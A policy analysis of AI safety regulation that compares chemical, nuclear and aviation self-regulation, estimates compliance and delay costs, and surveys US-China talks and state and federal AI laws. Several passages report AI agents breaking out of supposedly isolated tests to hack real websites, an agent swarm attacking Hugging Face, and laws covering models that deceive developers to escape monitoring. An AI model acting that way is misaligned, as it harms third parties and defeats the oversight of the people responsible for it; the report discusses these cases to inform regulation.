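Chemical makers and nuclear power companies both began to regulate themselves after disasters that threatened their whole industries. Self-regulation probably reduced accidents at chemical companies, but it did not reduce their pollution. It worked better in nuclear power, where a federal regulator backed it up. Mandatory rules can fail too. Boeing's 737 MAX went through a compulsory safety review, and two of the aircraft then crashed.

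### Chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company acting alone could do little for its reputation. In 1989 the industry's US trade association created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

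The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members but had never done so when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

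King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and tracked how far each company's plants were above or below that level. Members started out dirtier than other companies and improved more slowly. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, but none of their tests showed members improving faster.

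The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so someone looking only at the programme's members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the programme.

In an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out two weaknesses in this work. The test that allowed for fixed differences between plants relied on the few plants whose membership changed, and the output data were poor. A plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

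Their own method used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, if New Jersey pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow might find it cheaper to join Responsible Care. That pressure would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so a change there is better evidence of membership's effect. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), applied this approach and a related one to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase equals almost four years of lost progress. The early draft found no effect in most of its tests and a smaller increase in a few, so the exact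 figure is less reliable than the finding that membership did not help.

The same two researchers found the opposite for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants did, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of company that joined. Comparing members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. The larger estimate is based on 304 accidents and only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. Membership probably did prevent accidents, but the number is uncertain.

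The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, offer a plausible reason for the difference. An explosion costs the company itself a great deal in liability and insurance, and managers can often make one less likely by paying more attention. Cutting toxic emissions usually requires new equipment, and companies gained little by buying it because the law left several of the pollutants unregulated.

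The same reasoning probably applies to AI. A developer loses money if thieves copy its model's parameters or if its agent deletes a customer's files, so it has good reason to prevent both. It gains much less by stopping a criminal from using its model against strangers, which is the harm that worries Gates most.

From 2005 the chemical association required members to get certified by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) reports no significant effect on accidents either, though accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a modest benefit. An auditor can confirm that a company follows a code, but if the code sets no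 limit on pollution, the company can pass without polluting less. Outside evaluators of AI models will have the same problem if the safety frameworks they check contain no firm limits.

Responsible Care did help its members in other ways. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, by Li and Khanna (2018), found that members had fewer planned government inspections than other companies, though not fewer inspections overall. Regulators therefore seem to have trusted members more, even though members' emissions didn't justify it.

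### Nuclear power plants

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the industry to set and police higher standards of its own. That December, nuclear power companies founded the **Institute of Nuclear Power Operations** (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) was the first detailed account of what followed. Its title refers to the risk that another accident at any one company could ruin them all.

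The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that INPO sent about 20 people to each nuclear site every two years. Some were permanent inspectors, but most were on loan from other nuclear companies. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where they watched its staff respond to simulated emergencies. Then they graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant it had to shut down.

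Once a year, INPO's president revealed all the grades to the industry's 26 chief executives at a private meeting. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The companies' jointly owned insurer, which covers damage to the plants, also charged less for those with top grades. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its cover unless it arranged equivalent oversight, and none had ever left.

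INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The episode showed the rest of the industry that INPO had real power, but the process took more than three years.

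INPO still works in much the same way. It has about 375 staff and an annual budget of about $110 million, according to the NRC's May 2026 *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which INPO helped write. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every nuclear power company belonged to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident.

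Neither organisation caught everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO also keeps its grades secret, which may encourage plant staff to speak openly but leaves the public unable to check its work. In 1985 a review commissioned by the power companies recommended naming the best and worst plants publicly. This was the only recommendation the companies did not accept.

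### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing cannot sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of Boeing's employees to do much of the checking. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it appeared to be too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

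The House transportation committee's inquiry, published in September 2020, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported possible undue pressure.

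A panel of aviation authorities from several countries had already found, in October 2019, that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some of the officials certifying it did not fully understand the change.

A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary reached a more favorable view in January 2020, concluding that delegating work to companies was an effective way to certify aircraft. Congress kept the practice but tightened the rules that December. The FAA must now approve the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can be fined.

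The law Gates wants could fail in the same way. A federal office that reads only a developer's summary of its own tests may know as little about the model as the FAA knew about MCAS. The developer's testers would need a safe way to report problems directly to the office, and the office would have to review the model again whenever the developer changed it significantly after the tests.

### Could AI companies have their own INPO?

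The nuclear companies had several advantages that the chemical companies lacked. The nuclear industry had few companies, inspectors could see their failures fairly easily, and the companies knew that another accident would hurt them all. Defying INPO was expensive, and the NRC could close a plant. King and Lenox repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King later summarized the research in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adding that successful schemes check compliance impartially and have a way to revise their rules.

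There are even fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear companies, so it is easier for them to agree on standards and monitor one another. But some are in China, where an American industry body would have little influence.

AI developers share some of the losses from an accident. The July break-in at Hugging Face led to calls for rules on every developer, including those not involved. However, a company may gain customers if a rival's model causes a scandal. Nuclear companies competed much less when they founded INPO. Federal law also gives them a financial stake in one another's safety, because every reactor owner may have to help pay for the damage from a serious accident, according to the NRC. AI developers have no such arrangement, though Congress could create one.

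Some AI failures are visible to outsiders. Dastin reported for Reuters in August that technology from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked real websites during tests that were supposed to be isolated. The victim of a break-in may notice it, but when a developer skips a test or ignores a bad result, often only its own staff know. Nuclear inspectors can look for early signs of trouble, such as emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. AI researchers have not agreed on equivalent measures, so an inspector would find it harder to tell whether a laboratory had avoided accidents through good management or luck.

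An industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum could expel a member, but the threat would be weak because the company could keep selling its models. No federal law requires a company to belong to a safety body or carry insurance before it releases a model.

AI also has no federal regulator to back up self-regulation. CAISI, the government's AI testing office, can evaluate models but, unlike the NRC, cannot shut anything down. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cites a voluntary Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme as an example of what can happen without such a power. The programme, which began in 2004, left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

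The commission also foresaw practical difficulties in copying INPO, most of which apply to AI. Oil companies worried that cooperating on safety would lead to antitrust claims and that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. An engineer on loan from OpenAI could hardly inspect Anthropic without seeing how it trains its models. Permanent inspectors would be a better choice, and an industry body could afford to hire them. INPO matches industry salaries, which the government usually cannot.

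Congress could supply much of what is missing. The commission suggested that the government might let companies drill offshore only if they joined a safety institute. If AI companies similarly had to join one before releasing frontier models, expulsion from it would be a serious threat. But Congress would have to pass the kind of law that self-regulation is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Gates's own comparisons

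Gates has also looked to other industries, but as models for an international organisation. In August he called for one with elements of nuclear inspections and aviation regulation, Axios reported. According to GeekWire, he meant nuclear weapons inspections, so he was not proposing a body like INPO. Dastin adds that he also wanted to draw on the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

Governments that distrust each other would need someone else to check their promises about AI, as they do with weapons. But nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and hide. A model's parameters are a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Inspectors could more easily monitor the huge data centres where companies train frontier models, though they would still have to find out what the computers were doing.

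Gates's organisation would also face a political problem. The main nuclear treaty requires inspections of countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept inspections only voluntarily. They are also the two leading countries in AI, so the organisation would have to persuade both to accept much more scrutiny than the nuclear system requires of them.

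The ozone agreements are encouraging because they worked and because only a few companies made the harmful chemicals. But those companies could switch to substitutes, and nobody has a safe substitute for frontier AI that does the same work.

Aviation is probably the most useful of the three examples. An international body sets minimum standards, while national authorities certify aircraft and can ban unsafe ones from their airspace. This gives some protection when one regulator fails. China, for example, grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did. Countries could likewise share the results of AI safety evaluations and block a model that one of them had found dangerous. That would work reasonably well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but much less well for an open-weight model people had already downloaded.

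In the August essay, reposted as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates says AI differs from past innovations partly in how fast people can adopt it. Institutions modeled on those in other industries would therefore have to act faster. INPO's two-year interval between inspections would be far too long for a company that releases several frontier models in that time.

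## Would mandatory safeguards slow US companies or help China?

The paperwork under Gates's proposals would cost a frontier developer little compared with what it already spends. Opponents of a law mainly fear delays, which could cost far more. Whether a delay would help China depends largely on what the law delays. Delaying a finished model's public release by two months would probably do little damage to the American lead, but stopping a company from using each new model to build the next could eliminate most of that lead.

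### The case against a law

President Trump has usually made this argument briefly. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September he acknowledged that "We can put guardrails", but said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he posted that the danger was a hoax and compared it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he said only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also warned people not to "kill the Golden Goose". *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* (Business Standard) adds that building AI has accounted for a large share of US economic growth in his second term.

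By November Trump was arguing more from competition with China and less from the claim of a hoax. He told CBS's "60 Minutes" that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want rules that put the country in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. That brings him closer to Gates than his posts suggest. If he accepts some guardrails, the two men disagree about how much a particular rule would slow American companies.

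David Sacks has made the fullest argument that mandatory safeguards would slow US companies and help China. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes his August attack on a proposal he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis. It would create an AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks called the plan's self-regulation a "fig leaf" for a new government agency. Every model would have to wait for the agency's test before release, and he pointed out that the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years over new products. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said. In June he had put the American lead at only six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, so the US would lose that lead if approval really took years.

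Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes. Liability has the advantage that companies don't have to wait in a queue to release their products, but no developer could pay for the damage a pandemic would cause.

Speaker Johnson makes a narrower version of this argument. The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’* quotes him as saying that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". His objection is to a hurried law, and it is weaker against one that Congress debates over several months in 2027.

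### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the supplier's costs for an average "high-risk" system worth about €170,000. Verification would add perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. But the Commission had in mind products such as software that screens job applicants. The percentages don't carry over to frontier models, because the time needed to write a safety report doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of the model, which may be ten thousand times higher.

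The House's FRONTIER Act gives a better idea of the scale, since it reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. That is an average of about $3.3 billion a year. Suppose a company at this minimum employs 100 people full time on compliance, at $500,000 each, and pays outside assessors another $50 million a year:

- Total compliance cost: $50 million + $50 million = $100 million a year.
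- Share of development spending: $100 million ÷ $3,333 million = 3%.

The company's annual compliance spending would equal 11 days of its development spending, or about 3% of its yearly development budget. A developer with ten times the budget and the same compliance staff would spend 0.3%. The staffing figures are only an illustration, but actual staffing would have to be several times higher before the cost looked large.

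Some of this spending would not be new, because the leading developers already do much of the work voluntarily. A law would add formal reports, inspections and a lot of legal work. It would cost more for companies that do little testing now, and getting them to do more is part of its purpose.

Keeping the records Gates wants of what people do with a model could be more expensive, because the cost would grow with the number of users. Qualified testers are also scarce, and a law would make companies, auditors and the government compete to hire them.

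### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model would bring its developer an extra $6 billion in revenue a year. Each month of delay would postpone $500 million of that, five times the annual compliance budget in the example above. The developer might not lose all of it, because customers would keep paying for the previous model. If the rule applied to every company selling in the United States, American rivals would have to wait too, and a Chinese competitor could win customers mainly in other countries.

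The government can already impose such burdens without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it cut off all of them. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. The administration lifted its export controls on frontier AI 18 days later. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) reported that Trump boasted to "60 Minutes" that the Justice Department had told the head of one big AI company to "get ready to go to jail".

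Published criteria and deadlines might therefore save companies money, but only if Congress also limited the older powers. Under those powers, a developer that passed its safety review could still lose its customers on 90 minutes' notice.

Sacks's comparison with drugs and aircraft overstates the likely wait. The voluntary scheme created by Trump's own order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, and the longest wait in Amodei's November proposal is about 90 days. Sacks has a stronger case about the queue. Suppose a federal office can review 12 models a year and developers submit 18. The backlog would reach 12 models after two years, and a developer joining the queue then would wait a year for its review to start. If the office could review 24 a year, there would be hardly any queue. The delay under the same law could therefore be short or ruinous, depending on the office's staffing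 budget, which Congress sets separately and can cut later.

Reviews could also take longer if officials looked for more than Congress intended. After the midterm elections, Sacks predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department whose reviewers would object to "disinformation" as well as danger. Gates suggested nothing like this in his letter, but a vague statute would allow it, so Congress has good reason to list the dangers that reviewers may consider.

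Gates's plan would cause less delay than the one Sacks attacks, because sending a report to Washington takes almost no time. The delay would come from the power to enforce restrictions, and would mostly affect models with bad results.

Any delay also has to be weighed against the harm it might prevent. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. This is a worry rather than a forecast, but it gives a rough scale for comparison. A delay that costs $500 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by a quarter of a percentage point. The reduction would need to be larger if the cost of the delay also included customers' losses.

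### How much of the lead could a law use up?

Sacks's estimate of six to nine months dates from June. Trump told "60 Minutes" in November that China was "one year behind us". Neither man explained how he measured the gap, and both were arguing against regulation. The argument that safeguards would help China is strongest if the US lead is small. If the United States leads "by a lot", as Trump posted in September, it could take some precautions and stay ahead.

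The US lead in chips is larger than its lead in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy under licence. The Commerce Department had also just tightened the rules on renting computing power in overseas data centres. A safety law would leave these restrictions in place. But a lead of many years in chips seems to have given the United States a lead of only months in models, so chips alone won't protect the lead in models.

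The kind of delay matters most. Suppose an American developer finishes a new frontier model every three months, using each one to help build the next, and Congress then imposes a two-month wait. The table shows the month each model reaches the public.

| | No wait | Wait before public release | Wait before any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Second model | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Third model | 9 | 11 | 15 |
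| Fourth model | 12 | 14 | 20 |

If the wait applies only to public release, the company can train the second model while the first is under review, so every model arrives two months late but the delay doesn't grow. If the company may not use a model until the wait is over, and work on its successor stops in the meantime, each model adds another two months. By the fourth model the company is eight months behind, which is about the whole lead Sacks estimated. A real company would keep working with its older models, so it would lose less time than this, but the delay would still grow with each model.

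None of Gates's seven steps contains a wait of the second kind. However, *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that Gates's letter endorses recent essays by Amodei and by OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman. Amodei's latest essay includes a wait before companies use a new model to build the next. Gates also writes that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but "With AI, my feelings are different." In September he said safeguards would not dramatically slow the industry, but by December he seemed to think some slowing would be good. His September claim holds up well for the measures he lists himself but is much less secure for the proposals he now supports.

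Two things would reduce the effect of a delay before release. First, Chinese developers learn partly from American models. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, accuses them of illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers without permission. They can't do this until they have access to the American model, so a later release would delay their copies too. Second, a law could let the government and selected defenders use a model during the review, much as Anthropic gave Mythos to chosen partners first. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. That defence depends more on defenders having the best model than on everyone having it.

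### China's own rules

Trump also wrongly told "60 Minutes" that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *China has no guardrails*). Since August 2023 China has had national rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should not answer. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

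Much of this is censorship. The standard's first category of forbidden content is material that violates "core socialist values", and a model could get a perfect score and still give useful advice to a bioterrorist. The 2023 rules also exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test like the one that went wrong at OpenAI. China's guardrails are therefore mostly not the ones Gates wants. If Congress required serious biological and cyber tests, American developers would probably face a burden that their Chinese rivals do not.

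Even so, for three years Chinese developers have had to satisfy officials before launching a chatbot, and Sacks himself estimated that they were only six to nine months behind. They might be closer without the rules, but their progress suggests that a country can require review before release and still compete.

The Chinese government can also stop a company without citing a law. When Trump made his remark, his interviewer, Ross Douthat, replied that China has the guardrail of a totalitarian state. Beijing can therefore impose safeguards quickly, but it may not want to. Its public statements have been general. In September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump warns AI critics serve China, claims US regulatory power*. On a visit to Washington later that month, Xi Jinping said that AI must always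 remain under human control, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

That visit produced the first concrete result two days before NBC broadcast the Gates interview. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the two governments would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both points in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and said that the next round would take place in November.

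Expectations were modest before the summit, when Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Bessent was more ambitious in a 10 November speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be close to what Gates wants from the relationship. But a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was still no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

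Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The promise is worth having, but it covers the use of AI by soldiers, not by criminals or terrorists.

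Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, directly asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American developers in slowing down until safeguards caught up. None replied by his deadline of 22 September. According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, he wrote again at the end of the month to ask how they test models before release, whether they are building kill switches, and whether they would accept independent inspections.

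The companies' silence is weak evidence about what China would accept. The second letter also accused them of censorship, involvement in human rights abuses and support for the Chinese military, which probably made them less likely to reply. A Chinese company could hardly promise to admit foreign inspectors without Beijing's permission anyway. The letters do show that an agreement between companies won't extend to China by itself, and Khanna draws the same conclusion. He wants a treaty that would ban AI systems from improving themselves and require monitoring of frontier laboratories in both countries. VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026) reports that he thinks a treaty is unlikely soon. In the meantime, he proposes a working group of experts from both countries to suggest safety measures and ways to enforce them.

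### How far a shared interest goes

Gates answers the China argument by saying that China also has an interest in preventing attacks carried out with AI. He is right, and for some safeguards that answer is enough. A pandemic started with the help of an American model would kill Americans whatever China's rules were, so the United States gains from putting good filters on its own models even if China does nothing. China has the same reason to stop criminals from using a Chinese model against a Chinese bank. Neither country needs to trust or monitor the other before taking these steps.

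The shared interest is weaker in cybersecurity than in biology, because a hacking tool can be aimed, whereas a pathogen can spread back to the country that released it. Both governments also have hackers of their own. Each would like to stop criminals from using powerful models but keep their hacking abilities for itself. They might agree on rules against criminals and still object to any inspection that revealed what their own agencies could do.

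The sceptics have the stronger argument when it comes to slowing the growth of models' abilities. The United States and China face the same dilemma as two rival developers, so neither can rely on a promise that it can't check. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, doubts that Beijing would keep its word, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join an agreement. A working agreement would have to define what it limits, give inspectors access to large data centres in both countries, and set out a response to cheating. The United States is also an obstacle, because it would have to accept inspections too, and Trump said in Shenzhen that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

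Some checking is possible without a treaty. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's parameters, American officials can download the model and test whether its safeguards work. They can't test models the company keeps private this way, but they can check whether it has kept a promise to filter out help with biological weapons in the products people use. Exchanging test methods would also help both sides, provided they left out the details of the most dangerous biological tests, which could help someone make a weapon.

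The incident channel requires the least trust because a country protects itself by sending a warning. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company and nobody explained it for a week, as happened at Hugging Face, the Chinese government might reasonably take it for an attack by the US government. To avoid that, the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to report and how quickly, and have someone on duty at both ends.

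## How close are existing laws and the bills in Congress to what Gates asked for?

State laws already require incident reporting and disclosure of safety tests, but in weaker forms than Gates wants. The three main bills in Congress would also let the federal government stop a dangerous model, and two of them are stricter than his letter. None had passed by early December 2026, and Democrats will have too few seats in January to override a veto by themselves.

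### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed and explain what part outside evaluators played. About every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. California therefore gets some information about models that the public can't use yet, like the prototype in the July incident.

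Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

But the state definitions of an incident are narrow. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it didn't have to report the break-in to California. The definition of a catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that helped 60 people commit separate poisonings.

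New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the original text allowed. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

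Neither state can stop a model's release. Heron's developer could publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day if its own safety framework allowed it.

In *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, Tam reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has focused on protecting whistleblowers and giving staff a way to report risks internally. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for further laws, including safety standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

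### The European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires more. It has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and American companies must comply if they offer their models in the EU. Its strictest duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

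The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they normally give the European Commission's AI Office a safety report before a model goes on sale. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Several American developers have therefore agreed to give European officials much of what Gates wants them to give the US government.

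### Washington against the states

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws, and Congress could pre-empt them fully or partly. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour rule only if the federal law allowed states to set shorter deadlines.

Congress has so far declined to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In an executive order on 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe opposition to the order from both parties. Ron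 DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, insisted that his state would go on regulating AI.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws in this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). His argument is well supported in the case of the president's order, which instructs federal officials but repeals nothing. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress.

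By the end of November the administration had no statute to support its campaign, and SB 53 remained in force. But federal pressure has affected other states. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill much like California's. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled.

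Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. However, $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its assumptions about adoption and productivity. The argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because California and New York use similar definitions and their strictest rules apply to a handful of very large companies.

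The FTC can investigate AI developers without a new statute. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, including in how they handled safety incidents. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which works well when a company misleads customers about its safeguards but poorly when a company describes a dangerous model honestly and sells it anyway.

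### The three main bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

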